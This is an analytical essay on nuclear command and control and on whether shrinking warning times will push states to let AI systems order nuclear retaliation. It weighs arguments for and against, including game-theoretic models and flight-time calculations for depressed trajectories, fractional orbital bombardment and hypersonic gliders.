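# Short warning times and the pressure to automate nuclear retaliation

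## How a nuclear retaliation is ordered, and what automating it would mean

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, people, procedures and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. American documents abbreviate it NC3, for "nuclear command, control, and communications". Deterrence depends on it as much as on the weapons. To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering one. For that, missiles must survive, someone must learn of the attack, someone must give an order, and the order must reach the crews.

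Some strategists think this apparatus is becoming too slow. They worry about the decision window, the minutes a leader has to decide after detection and assessment, while crews can still carry out an order. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shortening that window so much that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". One could extend this argument to predict that short warning will lead states to let machines order retaliation, whatever they have promised. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "automating" means, which is easier to see once the present procedure is laid out.

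### From detection to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs it partly from interviews with former officials. The procedure begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations process the data and send it to three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

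Analysts then assess the launch by establishing where the missile started, what kind of booster it has and how it is climbing. In the timeline in Wright and Fetter's *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), the warning teams must rate their confidence that North America is under threat as none, medium or high. Somewhat later, ground radars detect the warheads themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls this cross-check "dual phenomenology", meaning that an assessment has to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The rule exists because whatever causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

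If the warning holds up, officers notify the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a conference call that adds increasingly senior people as the information becomes clearer. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip most of these steps and bring in the president at once.

The president alone decides whether to retaliate, without needing the agreement of any general, minister or member of Congress. An aide carries a briefcase with a book of prepared strike options. If none of them fits, planners can draw up a new one, provided it is small and there is time. The president can also wait to see whether anything lands. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, as saying the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

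The order reaches launch crews quickly. The president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity, and the command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with ones from their own safes, then fire the missiles, which nobody can recall. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys to launch. As Knight-Boyle points out, the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused.

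People are involved at every stage after the first, but most of them have little to decide. The launch crews check that an order is authentic and then execute it. When there is warning of an attack, only the president decides whether to retaliate, and the argument about automation concerns that decision.

### Firing before the warheads land, or after

Leaders who believe the warning have two broad options. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads explode; US official texts usually call this "launch under attack". Riding out means absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever weapons survive.

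Launch on warning exists mainly because missiles in silos sit at fixed locations that an enemy can target. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president who waits still has forces to retaliate with. Critics want to abolish the option to launch promptly because it could start a war by mistake, and without it a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president is already free to wait and that having both options strengthens deterrence. They are right that the president can wait, but this does less to address the worry about pressure, since an adviser can always warn that the silo missiles will soon be destroyed.

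It is also not quite clear how early the prompt option becomes available. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine permits it only when both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Knight-Boyle thinks a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before ground systems report. Both may be right, because Wright and Fetter describe doctrine, while Knight-Boyle describes what a person with sole authority could do. The president's guidance to the planners is classified. If radar has to confirm the attack first, the decision window opens late, and it shrinks further the longer missiles stay below the radar horizon.

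Riding out an attack leaves a country vulnerable to decapitation, an attack meant to kill leaders or cut their communications so that nobody orders a retaliation. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys most US nuclear forces, which are spread over hundreds of silos, dispersed bombers and hidden submarines. But they count five command sites of the highest priority, which an attacker could target with five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. So even a country whose weapons are very likely to survive an attack can worry that no one will be left to order their use.

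### Degrees of delegation

Machines already do some of this work, and a state could automate more of it without building anything close to a doomsday device. It could instead delegate authority to other people.

The mildest form of automation is machine-processed warning. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Most of the older automation in nuclear operations follows if-then rules that experts wrote by hand. Such systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but often do badly in novel ones, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green 2019). That weakness matters here because nobody has experience of detecting a real nuclear attack.

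Next, software could go beyond describing the threat and rank possible responses, leaving a leader to choose among them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) is uneasy even about software recommending responses. People under stress tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias), and leaders may not know which parts of a briefing came from software. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described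 integration into "nuclear systems" as under way, though that phrase may cover more than the launch process.

Under predelegation, a leader authorizes military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various forms, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Like automation, predelegation addresses the problem of a leader who is dead or out of reach. It needs no machine, but it increases the number of people who are able to start a nuclear war.

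A dead hand is a system that acts when leaders can no longer be reached, either by releasing retaliation or by passing the authority for it to someone else. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the known example, and in Schwartz and Horowitz's account it did the latter, handing launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. That officer still had a choice. (Accounts differ on how much Perimeter could do by itself.)

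An automated launch system, once switched on, fires nuclear weapons when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people would still design such a system, activate it and perhaps retain some means of overriding it. But human judgement would go into the programming, months or years ahead, rather than being exercised at the time of launch.

These forms are hard to rank by danger. A commander with standing permission to fire before any bomb has exploded may well be a greater risk than a dead-hand system that stays inactive until bombs have exploded in its own country.

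### Two kinds of trigger

An automated launch system has to respond to something, and the choice of trigger changes nearly everything about it.

One design launches on warning, before the warheads arrive. Sensors report incoming missiles, software classifies the report as an attack, and the system launches the retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin propose such a system, although their article is titled "America Needs a 'Dead Hand.'" The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and artificial intelligence would then detect the attack, select from the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin distinguish this from Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand," which they class as a "dead man" switch.

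The other design waits for both nuclear explosions on home soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. Perimeter used both conditions, checking radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors and then the communications link.

A warning trigger is meant to protect against the loss of a state's weapons. It helps only if those weapons would not survive the attack, so a state whose missiles are mostly at sea has little use for it. A state that fears losing its leaders can use an explosion trigger instead, accepting that the attack will destroy some of its arsenal and relying on the rest. This makes an explosion trigger nearly useless to a state with a few missiles in known silos.

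The two triggers also fail in different ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) sorts the outcomes of a warning into four cases, according to whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. A warning trigger removes the two cases where the president holds back. That leaves prompt retaliation against a real attack or a nuclear strike on a country that has launched nothing, and bad sensor data is enough to cause the second. An explosion trigger avoids this error because a false satellite reading doesn't produce a blast wave. It could still go wrong if an accidental or terrorist detonation coincided with a communications blackout, or if surviving leaders wanted to stop the launch but were cut off. It could also fail silently if the attack destroyed the sensors or radio links it relies on.

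The two systems would also differ in how long they had to run. Lowther and McGiffin write that Soviet leaders were to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing command of their forces. A warning trigger meant to defeat a surprise attack would have to run continuously for years, because leaders wouldn't know when to switch it on. Any fault in the warning system during that time could cause it to fire.

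### The claim in five steps

The prediction that short warning will lead to automated retaliation breaks down into five steps:

1. Warning time is shrinking.
2. Shorter warning time endangers retaliation, because a state may lose its weapons, its leaders or its communications before anyone gives an order.
3. A machine would restore the ability to retaliate.
4. Nothing less dangerous would restore it. (The rival remedies include forces that are harder to destroy, better-protected leaders and predelegation.)
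5. Leaders would accept the loss of control.

The prediction goes further than Lowther and McGiffin's essay, which did most to prompt it. They argue strongly for the first two steps, but on the third they concede that AI may relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and they leave the fourth open. They discuss three alternatives: a more robust second-strike capability, striking first when intelligence indicates an impending attack, and giving the adversary equally little warning. They find drawbacks in all three and say that their main concern is not which course America takes.

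Few people defend the fifth step outright. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, given the risk of malfunction and hacking. They make an exception for states that fear decapitation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made a similar argument in 2019, that risky automation may look more attractive to a country the more it doubts that it could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz propose strengthening second-strike forces, which amounts to denying step four.

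The argument justifies automating retaliation only if its first four steps are true. It could still correctly predict that a government will automate even if some of those steps are false, because leaders act on what they believe about their own vulnerability. A government that wrongly thought it was losing its ability to retaliate might automate for no good reason. The strength of the argument can also depend on the trigger. Shorter warning times directly strengthen the case for a system that fires on warning, but they strengthen the case for one triggered by explosions only to the extent that they put leaders in more danger.

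According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. But the international consensus on human control is "nonbinding", in Shanahan's word, and the governments most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would have the strongest reason to abandon it.

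## The case for automated retaliation and the replies in deterrence theory

Lowther and McGiffin had been designing courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, and the work left them worried about time. As they see it, a president has to get through three tasks, "detect, decide, and direct", before an attack wrecks the means of completing them. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the flight to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons and cruise missiles that radar struggles to see are now cutting it again, and they quote a RAND engineer who gives a hypersonic cruise missile perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. They call the trend "attack-time compression". (Some of the new missiles are slower than the old ones, but suppose for now that they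 are right.)

Short flight times would matter less if the command system could survive an attack. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to critics, Lowther (2019) doubts that it can. In peacetime a president can use the full range of communication systems, known as the "thick line". Only a hardened subset, the "thin line", is supposed to keep working after an attack. Lowther fears that both could fail before a president has assessed the attack, reviewed the options and given an order. An enemy who believed this, even wrongly, might think a surprise attack worth trying.

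### Four ways out

The essay, also published by Air University, the US Air Force's school for officers, describes the three alternatives to automation. The first is to make the US second-strike force harder to destroy, which could be done by putting new land-based missiles on roads and rails instead of in the old silos. The second is pre-emption, which would depend on better surveillance of an enemy's preparations. The third is to place missiles near Russian and Chinese borders and coasts to put Moscow and Beijing under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would negotiate.

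Lowther and McGiffin's objections to the three alternatives are uneven in quality. They call pre-emption "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than the destruction of American society. They say shared danger produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but admit that it leads to an arms race if one power, such as China, refuses to bargain. They object that a sturdier second-strike force would require redoing a modernization plan that already costs $494 billion over ten years. They add that the first strike would kill many Americans, might kill the leadership, and would damage the arsenal and its communications.

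The complaint about American deaths is odd, because missiles launched in retaliation don't stop warheads already in flight. The same Americans would die under an automated system. Automation would save them only by deterring the attack, and Lowther and McGiffin accept that a sturdier second strike could also deter it.

The fourth option, the automated system, changes the order of the tasks, because the president decides before there is any attack to detect. Lowther calls this "decide-detect-direct". AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repetition, but nobody can rehearse a real nuclear war that way, so Lowther and McGiffin think a narrow system for analysis is more feasible than a general one that learns. They call artificial intelligence "no panacea" and its failures "numerous". Even with its help, they write, a president may have six minutes at most, which remains a fundamental problem.

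But if the president has already decided, there is no six-minute decision left to make. The caveat makes sense only for software that advises a president during an attack, a much more modest proposal than software that responds by itself. Lowther and McGiffin move between the two without saying so. Critics mostly attacked the idea of software that responds by itself. Lowther called this a straw man and described an "artificial intelligence-informed" system, which sounds like software that advises. Yet in the same reply he called decide-detect-direct "easily conceivable". He also explained that the title was meant to provoke. In March 2024 War on the Rocks published a second article by the pair, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

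### Why a slow answer may be good enough

Delay is a problem only for a state whose forces might not survive to retaliate later. When asked about the proposal in *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that a country with secure second-strike forces "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". A missile that reaches Washington ten minutes sooner doesn't make American submarines on patrol easier to sink. As far as weapons are concerned, this is a strong reply to the second step of the argument for automation, that shorter warning endangers retaliation, and it applies to any state with enough warheads at sea.

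Submarines don't fully answer Lowther's worry about leaders and communications, because they are no use if nobody can tell them to fire. In *Whither Skynet?*, the most detailed rebuttal, O'Brien (2019) proposes mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up longer. He also suggests sending submarines out with a "Letter of Last Resort", a British practice in which the prime minister writes orders by hand and the captain opens them only after concluding that the government is gone.

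The danger in Lowther and McGiffin's system comes from who or what judges that the time to retaliate has come, not from deciding in advance, which the prime minister also does in the letter. A submarine captain can wait for days, listening for radio broadcasts and looking for other signs of life, while software that must fire before the warheads land has only minutes of sensor data.

O'Brien thinks this data would be bad just when it was needed. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong reason to feed false information to American sensors. During a war, the satellites and communication links that supply the system become targets, sometimes because conventional forces depend on them too. Go players don't have this problem, because both can see the whole board.

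Lowther replied that critics demand perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. He argued that layers of security have prevented nuclear accidents so far, and that an AI system would have layers too. He also expected the technology's limits to shrink within a decade, and he was largely right. Schwartz and Horowitz now think that recent advances make automated launch easily credible as a technical matter, and O'Brien's doubts about whether AI could ever manage the task now look mistaken. But even a more capable program can't practice on a real nuclear war or get data from a satellite that has been shot down. Checks also take time, which weakens Lowther's argument about layers. A system built to save minutes has to leave out some checks, starting with the person who could disbelieve the alarm.

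The same technology also has a more modest use. At *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event on AI in nuclear command held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Sarah Mineiro argued for relying on AI more. She said a missile attack leaves roughly 25 to 30 minutes, and the president gets more of that time to think if machines process sensor data and work out flight paths faster. She admitted to exaggerating for the sake of the debate, but still excluded automated weapons release. O'Brien also favors this kind of automation. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that connected such reports quickly might have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads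 were probably already there.

Most people who see benefits in nuclear AI stop short of endorsing automated launch. Cox and Williams (2021), in *The Unavoidable Technology*, think AI can steady deterrence as long as humans keep the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), CNAS says the gains would come from better warning and more resilient second-strike forces. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants language models to help the Pentagon understand how wars escalate, but in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* he expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits. Lin (2025) found the wider literature predominantly negative, based on a search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022 that excluded articles about the US military's own views and about arms control.

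Mineiro's opponent, Paul Scharre, objected that a president who depends on a machine's assessment has already handed over part of the decision. This is a drawback of machine-processed warning, and its size depends on how readily people defer to software. Still, if the problem is a shortage of minutes, faster detection addresses it directly and leaves someone able to say no. Short warning times are a decent argument for automating the early part of the process, but a poor one for automating the launch when a state has submarines at sea.

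### Giving up the choice

Another argument for automated retaliation would apply even if warning times were long, because it concerns whether anyone believes the threat.

Once a nuclear attack has left a country in ruins, retaliating won't bring anyone back, and it may provoke a second attack on the survivors. A leader who weighed only the consequences might hold back, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat that would be irrational to carry out becomes believable if the threatener visibly gives up the ability to choose. Handing the decision to a computer is one way to do that. As Schwartz and Horowitz observe, the computer will launch however ruinous the result, unless it has been programmed to take that into account.

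The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose A, a state making a nuclear threat, is playing a game of chicken with B, the state it wants to stop. Driving on means crossing A's line for B and carrying out the threat for A. As long as both can steer, each should drive on if the other will swerve, and swerve if the other won't. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window, B must choose between swerving, with a payoff of −1, and crashing, with a payoff of −100. B therefore swerves, and A wins because it gave up its own option to swerve.

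This works only if B sees A throw the wheel out, believes that A has no spare, and still has time to turn. If B throws its own wheel out at the same moment, both die. Likewise, an automated launch system can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows that it exists, knows what triggers it, and believes that it has been switched on.

Even a small chance that A's wheel is gone can be reason enough for B to swerve. Suppose B puts that chance at *p* and assumes that A will swerve if it still can. Compared with swerving, driving on gains B 1 point if A can steer and loses B 99 points if A can't. B therefore does better to swerve whenever 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 percent. The 1 percent figure depends on invented payoffs, but the threshold is low whenever a crash is far worse than backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz think automated threats can likewise work without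 the target being certain, and their survey experiments in Britain found a modest effect of this kind.

The low threshold weakens the case for using the machine to deter an all-out nuclear attack. A country thinking of destroying American cities already faces a human president who might retaliate out of anger, out of duty or because the plan calls for it. Few attackers would put the chance of that below 1 percent. If a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter them, making it certain adds little. The machine makes more difference when a human's threat is barely believable. In Schwartz and Horowitz's example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Few people would expect a Russian leader to risk Moscow over Estonia, but they might believe the threat if a computer controlled the launch. The commitment argument still holds, but mainly as a reason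 why an aggressor might be tempted to automate. It gives much less support to the defensive system that Lowther and McGiffin propose.

### Proving that the wheel is gone

A state that automates its nuclear response may struggle to prove it has done so, because software is hard to observe. Horowitz and colleagues, borrowing an image from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, compare a state that can't demonstrate its automation to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't get it out of the window. The state has lost its flexibility, but its adversary doesn't know. The researchers conclude that this would make a crisis less stable. That seems right, and it is the worst position for the state to be in, because it takes on the danger of automation without gaining the deterrent effect.

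A state could prove that it had automated retaliation by showing the adversary the code, but no state is likely to offer this because the adversary might find a flaw. Even a full inspection would reveal little about what the state installed the following week. And if an automated threat brings advantages when others believe it, a state can gain them without risking an accident by falsely claiming to have the system. Other states can work this out, so they should doubt the claim.

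Schwartz and Horowitz describe several factors that could still make a claim to have automated nuclear retaliation more believable. A leader who is badly losing a war, or an autocrat known to distrust the army, may seem desperate enough to do it. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim. None of this amounts to verification, but by the arithmetic above, it wouldn't have to.

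If a rumour of an automated launch system gives a government nearly as much leverage as the system itself, a sensible government that wants the leverage should spread the rumour and build nothing. The commitment argument therefore predicts claims of automated launch better than it predicts automated launch, a conclusion Schwartz and Horowitz don't quite reach. A government might still build the system if it expected foreign spies to check whether it existed, or if its leaders were wrongly convinced by their own argument.

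Any government would want an off switch for an automated retaliation system in case it malfunctioned. But the switch weakens the threat, because an adversary can press on in a crisis and wait for the leader to use it. Removing the switch makes the commitment to retaliate real, but also leaves no way to stop the system if it malfunctions. A state therefore has to trade safety against credibility, and better engineering can't give it both in full.

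The risk of accidental launch also weakens the threat, which works because B is safer backing down. If A's machine might fire anyway, B gains less by backing down, and at some point disabling the machine first starts to look attractive.

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but keeps it secret, which the title character points out defeats its purpose. The real Soviet Union later did much the same with Perimeter. Drawing on accounts from former Soviet officers, Horowitz and colleagues explain the secrecy by arguing that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A general secretary who received an ambiguous report of an American attack would feel pressure to fire before losing the chance, but he could wait if he trusted Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if the attack was real and killed everyone in the Kremlin.

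This reasoning is stronger than the commitment argument because it doesn't rely on threats, so the state doesn't have to convince its adversary of anything. The device gives people more time to decide. But the reasoning only makes sense for a system that waits for nuclear explosions at home, so it doesn't support Lowther and McGiffin's design, which acts on warning. A letter in a submarine's safe could also give a leader the same reassurance with less machinery. Secrecy is another drawback, because an enemy planning a strike on the leadership won't know what it would set off. Lowther and McGiffin write that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, the system protected Soviet leaders better after it was no longer secret.

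### Two fast systems facing each other

So far only one side has had a machine. Suppose Russia and the United States each ran a system that fired on warning.

In engineering, a system is "tightly coupled" when one event directly causes the next, with little time or opportunity for people to step in. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation tightens the coupling inside a single country's command system. Two such systems facing each other would also be coupled through their sensors, because a launch by one side would set off the other side's warning system.

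If both sides automate retaliation, a stray missile, a false reading or a small strike intended as a signal would be enough to start a nuclear exchange. The first system classifies the event as an attack and launches an approved response. The second system then detects a real attack and responds correctly by its own rules. Both systems could work perfectly after the initial error and still destroy both countries. When people are in charge, the best chance of stopping at that stage is that someone on one side decides not to retaliate, and automated launch removes that chance.

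Schwartz and Horowitz mention a civilian precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The market recovered most of the loss the same day, and exchanges cancelled some of the most absurd trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

Automation could also cause escalation before any missile is launched. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state preparing a surprise attack may look a lot like a state that fears one and is preparing to launch under attack. If software raised one side's alert level in response to movements on the other, the other side's software could register the higher alert as a threat and respond in kind. A system that launches only in response to incoming missiles wouldn't launch because of a higher alert, but both sides would have more weapons ready and less patience for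 ambiguous signals.

How far the reply about interaction applies depends on what triggers the systems. A radar fault could cause two warning-triggered systems to escalate against each other, but not two dead hands. Against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the reply is very strong for a theoretical argument, because they never discuss what happens if Russia or China builds a similar system.

Keeping humans in charge of the launch doesn't fully solve the problem of speed. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that today's AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a less direct risk. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about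 nuclear weapons, and so adopt launch on warning or predelegation. He answers that war plans already allow for conventional defeat under stress and at short notice, but concedes that this is less convincing when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

Schelling described how two countries that would both prefer peace can frighten each other into war, because each considers striking first when it thinks the other might. Automated retaliation could in principle reduce this fear. On Schelling's definition, the nuclear balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by going first, and a reliable dead hand would help to guarantee that. However, the adversary can't see that the machine is only for retaliation, and faster command systems are just as useful for a first strike. The adversary would also have to fear the machine's mistakes, and might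 respond by speeding up its own procedures or by planning to blind the machine's sensors early in a war.

The dispute over the 2019 essay is a small example of how each side's response to a threat can give the other a reason to respond in turn. Lowther and McGiffin want a faster American system because of new Russian weapons. O'Brien points out that Russia built those weapons to get past American missile defences, which it fears could, combined with precise conventional missiles, give the United States a first-strike advantage. An automated American system on permanent alert would give Russia another reason to respond.

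### Who would feel the pull

Nearly all of these replies depend on a state having forces that can survive an attack. The case for automation looks different for states without such forces. Some simple algebra shows why Horowitz and colleagues expect the least secure states to take the most risks with automation.

A state gets a warning of attack and thinks it is real with probability *p*. If the attack is real, waiting will lose the state retaliatory power worth *M*. Deaths from the attack don't count towards *M*, because firing doesn't prevent them. If the attack isn't real, firing starts a nuclear war for nothing, a harm of size *F*. Firing therefore makes sense only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* must be greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). When *M* is a hundredth of *F*, the state should be about 99 percent sure before it fires. When *M* equals *F*, it should fire at anything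 above 50 percent. A country with submarines at sea is in the first position, while one with a few missiles in known places may feel that it is in the second.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues, citing the researcher Lora Saalman, reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, while American officials worried first about false alarms. The Chinese officials held this view partly because they considered their own early warning inadequate. The problem probably isn't confined to China. A state with vulnerable missiles will often have poor sensors too, so the government with the strongest motive to automate would be giving its machine the worst data.

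In a 2026 article, Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might find automation relatively tempting if they see themselves as highly vulnerable. He treats this as a prediction that the coming years will test. His reasons for doubt are that armed forces want weapons that work, that they increasingly understand how algorithms fail, and that leaders dislike limiting their own choices in a matter this grave. Even a government that fears decapitation might see the case for automation and still decide against it. Schwartz and Horowitz's remedy, stronger second-strike forces, affects *M* directly, though it is slow and expensive for a poor country with a powerful enemy.

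Autocracies complicate the prediction. Horowitz notes that dictators often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons or turn against the regime. Replacing some of those officers with software would reduce that risk, although a dictator who wants to control everything might also be reluctant to involve a computer in the launch order. A ruler who automated out of distrust for his officers would do it whether the warning time was thirty minutes or six.

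## Calculations of how much warning new missiles leave

Lowther and McGiffin support their claim about shrinking warning times with quotations from engineers and government reports rather than calculations. Physicists outside government have calculated that most of the new missiles would reach the United States from Russia only a few minutes sooner than the old ones. But the time left after radar confirms an attack has shrunk much more.

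### An ordinary attack, minute by minute

Wright and Fetter's baseline is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia on its usual high arc. They describe what would happen on the American side, citing a timeline by Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer. They compare this with an attack by a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), in which a rocket puts a warhead into low orbit and a small engine brings it down on its target before it has gone once around the Earth. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. A Chinese test in 2021 revived concern about these systems.

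| Event | ICBM (minutes after launch) | FOBS (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket's exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| Analysts work out the launch site, rocket type and path | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Officers notify the president and call advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Radars detect the warheads | 10 | 15 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | from 10 |
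| The engine that brings the warhead down starts firing | – | 17 |
| The engine stops and the target becomes clear | – | 18 |
| Warheads explode | 30 | 20 |

The timeline has no row for sending the president's order and carrying it out, so subtracting 10 from 30 gives too high an answer. Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) write in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* that the president must decide at least nine minutes before impact to be sure of launching every silo missile before a warhead destroys it. A 1975 RAND report cited by the National Security Archive (2019) supports this figure, with Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision.

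In the ICBM attack, the president can order a launch as late as minute 21 and still save the silo missiles. The briefing is over and radar has confirmed the attack by minute 10, which leaves 11 minutes to decide. In the FOBS attack, the deadline is minute 11, one minute after the briefing ends, but radar doesn't confirm the attack until minute 15. A president who followed dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radar must both detect the attack, would be four minutes too late.

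That calculation assumes the warheads are heading for the silos. If they are heading for Washington, the order has to get out before they arrive, but the missiles can launch later. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis puts the American launch process for ICBMs at two minutes, so sending the order presumably takes no longer. That would give a president facing a FOBS attack on Washington about eight minutes to decide on satellite warning alone, or three after radar confirms the attack. Wright and Fetter conclude that an undisguised FOBS attack would leave time to respond, so an attacker couldn't count on preventing retaliation. This looks right for an attack on the leadership, but for an attack on the silos it seems to require that the president either act without waiting for radar or accept losing the silo missiles and rely on the submarines.

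Eleven minutes is a fairly high estimate even for an ordinary ICBM attack. Wright and Fetter's timeline gives the president seven minutes to deliberate. Blair gave "roughly six minutes" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and at most 10 according to The Japan Times (2017). Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves the president two or three minutes at best. All these estimates concern a type of missile in service for more than 60 years. They differ because nobody knows how long it would take to rule out a false alarm and get the right people on the phone, or how much margin to leave for the launch. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about as large as the loss of time people attribute to the new weapons.

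In this timeline, analyzing the satellite data takes three of the ten minutes before the president has heard the options, and notifying the president and gathering advisers takes five. A program that classified the launch instantly would therefore give the president about three more minutes. That extra time is worth having, and Sarah Mineiro argued for this modest kind of automation. But radar would not detect the warheads any sooner.

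### Flatter paths

Wright and Fetter consider a 7,500-kilometer flight to Washington from the nearest Russian ICBM base. A ballistic missile would normally take the path that needs the least energy, on which the warhead climbs to about 1,370 kilometers. A depressed trajectory peaks at around 300 kilometers and is shorter, but the missile has to go faster and so can carry less. A FOBS warhead stays lower still, at about 120 kilometers.

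| Path from Russia to Washington | Flight time | Payload compared with the usual arc |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arc | about 30 minutes | 100% |
| Depressed trajectory | about 21 minutes | 80% |
| FOBS | about 18.5 minutes | 45%, including the engine that brings the warhead down |

Flattening the missile's path saves nine of the eleven and a half minutes and needs no orbital technology. Using FOBS as well saves the other two and a half but cuts the remaining payload by more than two-fifths, so it is a poor choice for a country that mainly wants speed. Wright and Fetter think a country would be more likely to build FOBS to get under American missile defenses, because the heat sensors on the long-range interceptors don't work at such low altitudes.

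The depressed trajectory is imperfect evidence that short flight times are nothing new, because Wright and Fetter found no public evidence that Russia or China has ever tested a long-range missile on one. The warhead would spend longer in the atmosphere and absorb more heat than on its usual path, so a country that hadn't tested it might not trust the heat shield. Russia could probably fly an ICBM on the 21-minute path, but it has already deployed the hypersonic glider.

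### Gliders

A hypersonic glide vehicle goes up on the same kind of rocket as an ICBM, drops back into the atmosphere early, and then glides to its target at heights of around 40 to 50 kilometers. Russia began deploying one, the Avangard, in 2019. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The term is a little misleading because ordinary long-range warheads reach about Mach 20. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a research organization that works for the US government, says these weapons differ from ballistic missiles in their ability to maneuver, not in their speed.

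Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a hypersonic glider and a ballistic warhead to find out which arrives first. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and took its lift and drag from analyses of the HTV-2's test flights. Their computer model tracked the glider's speed, height and position through the glide and final dive. They gave the ballistic warhead the same weight and rocket, and simulated it on both the usual arc and a depressed trajectory.

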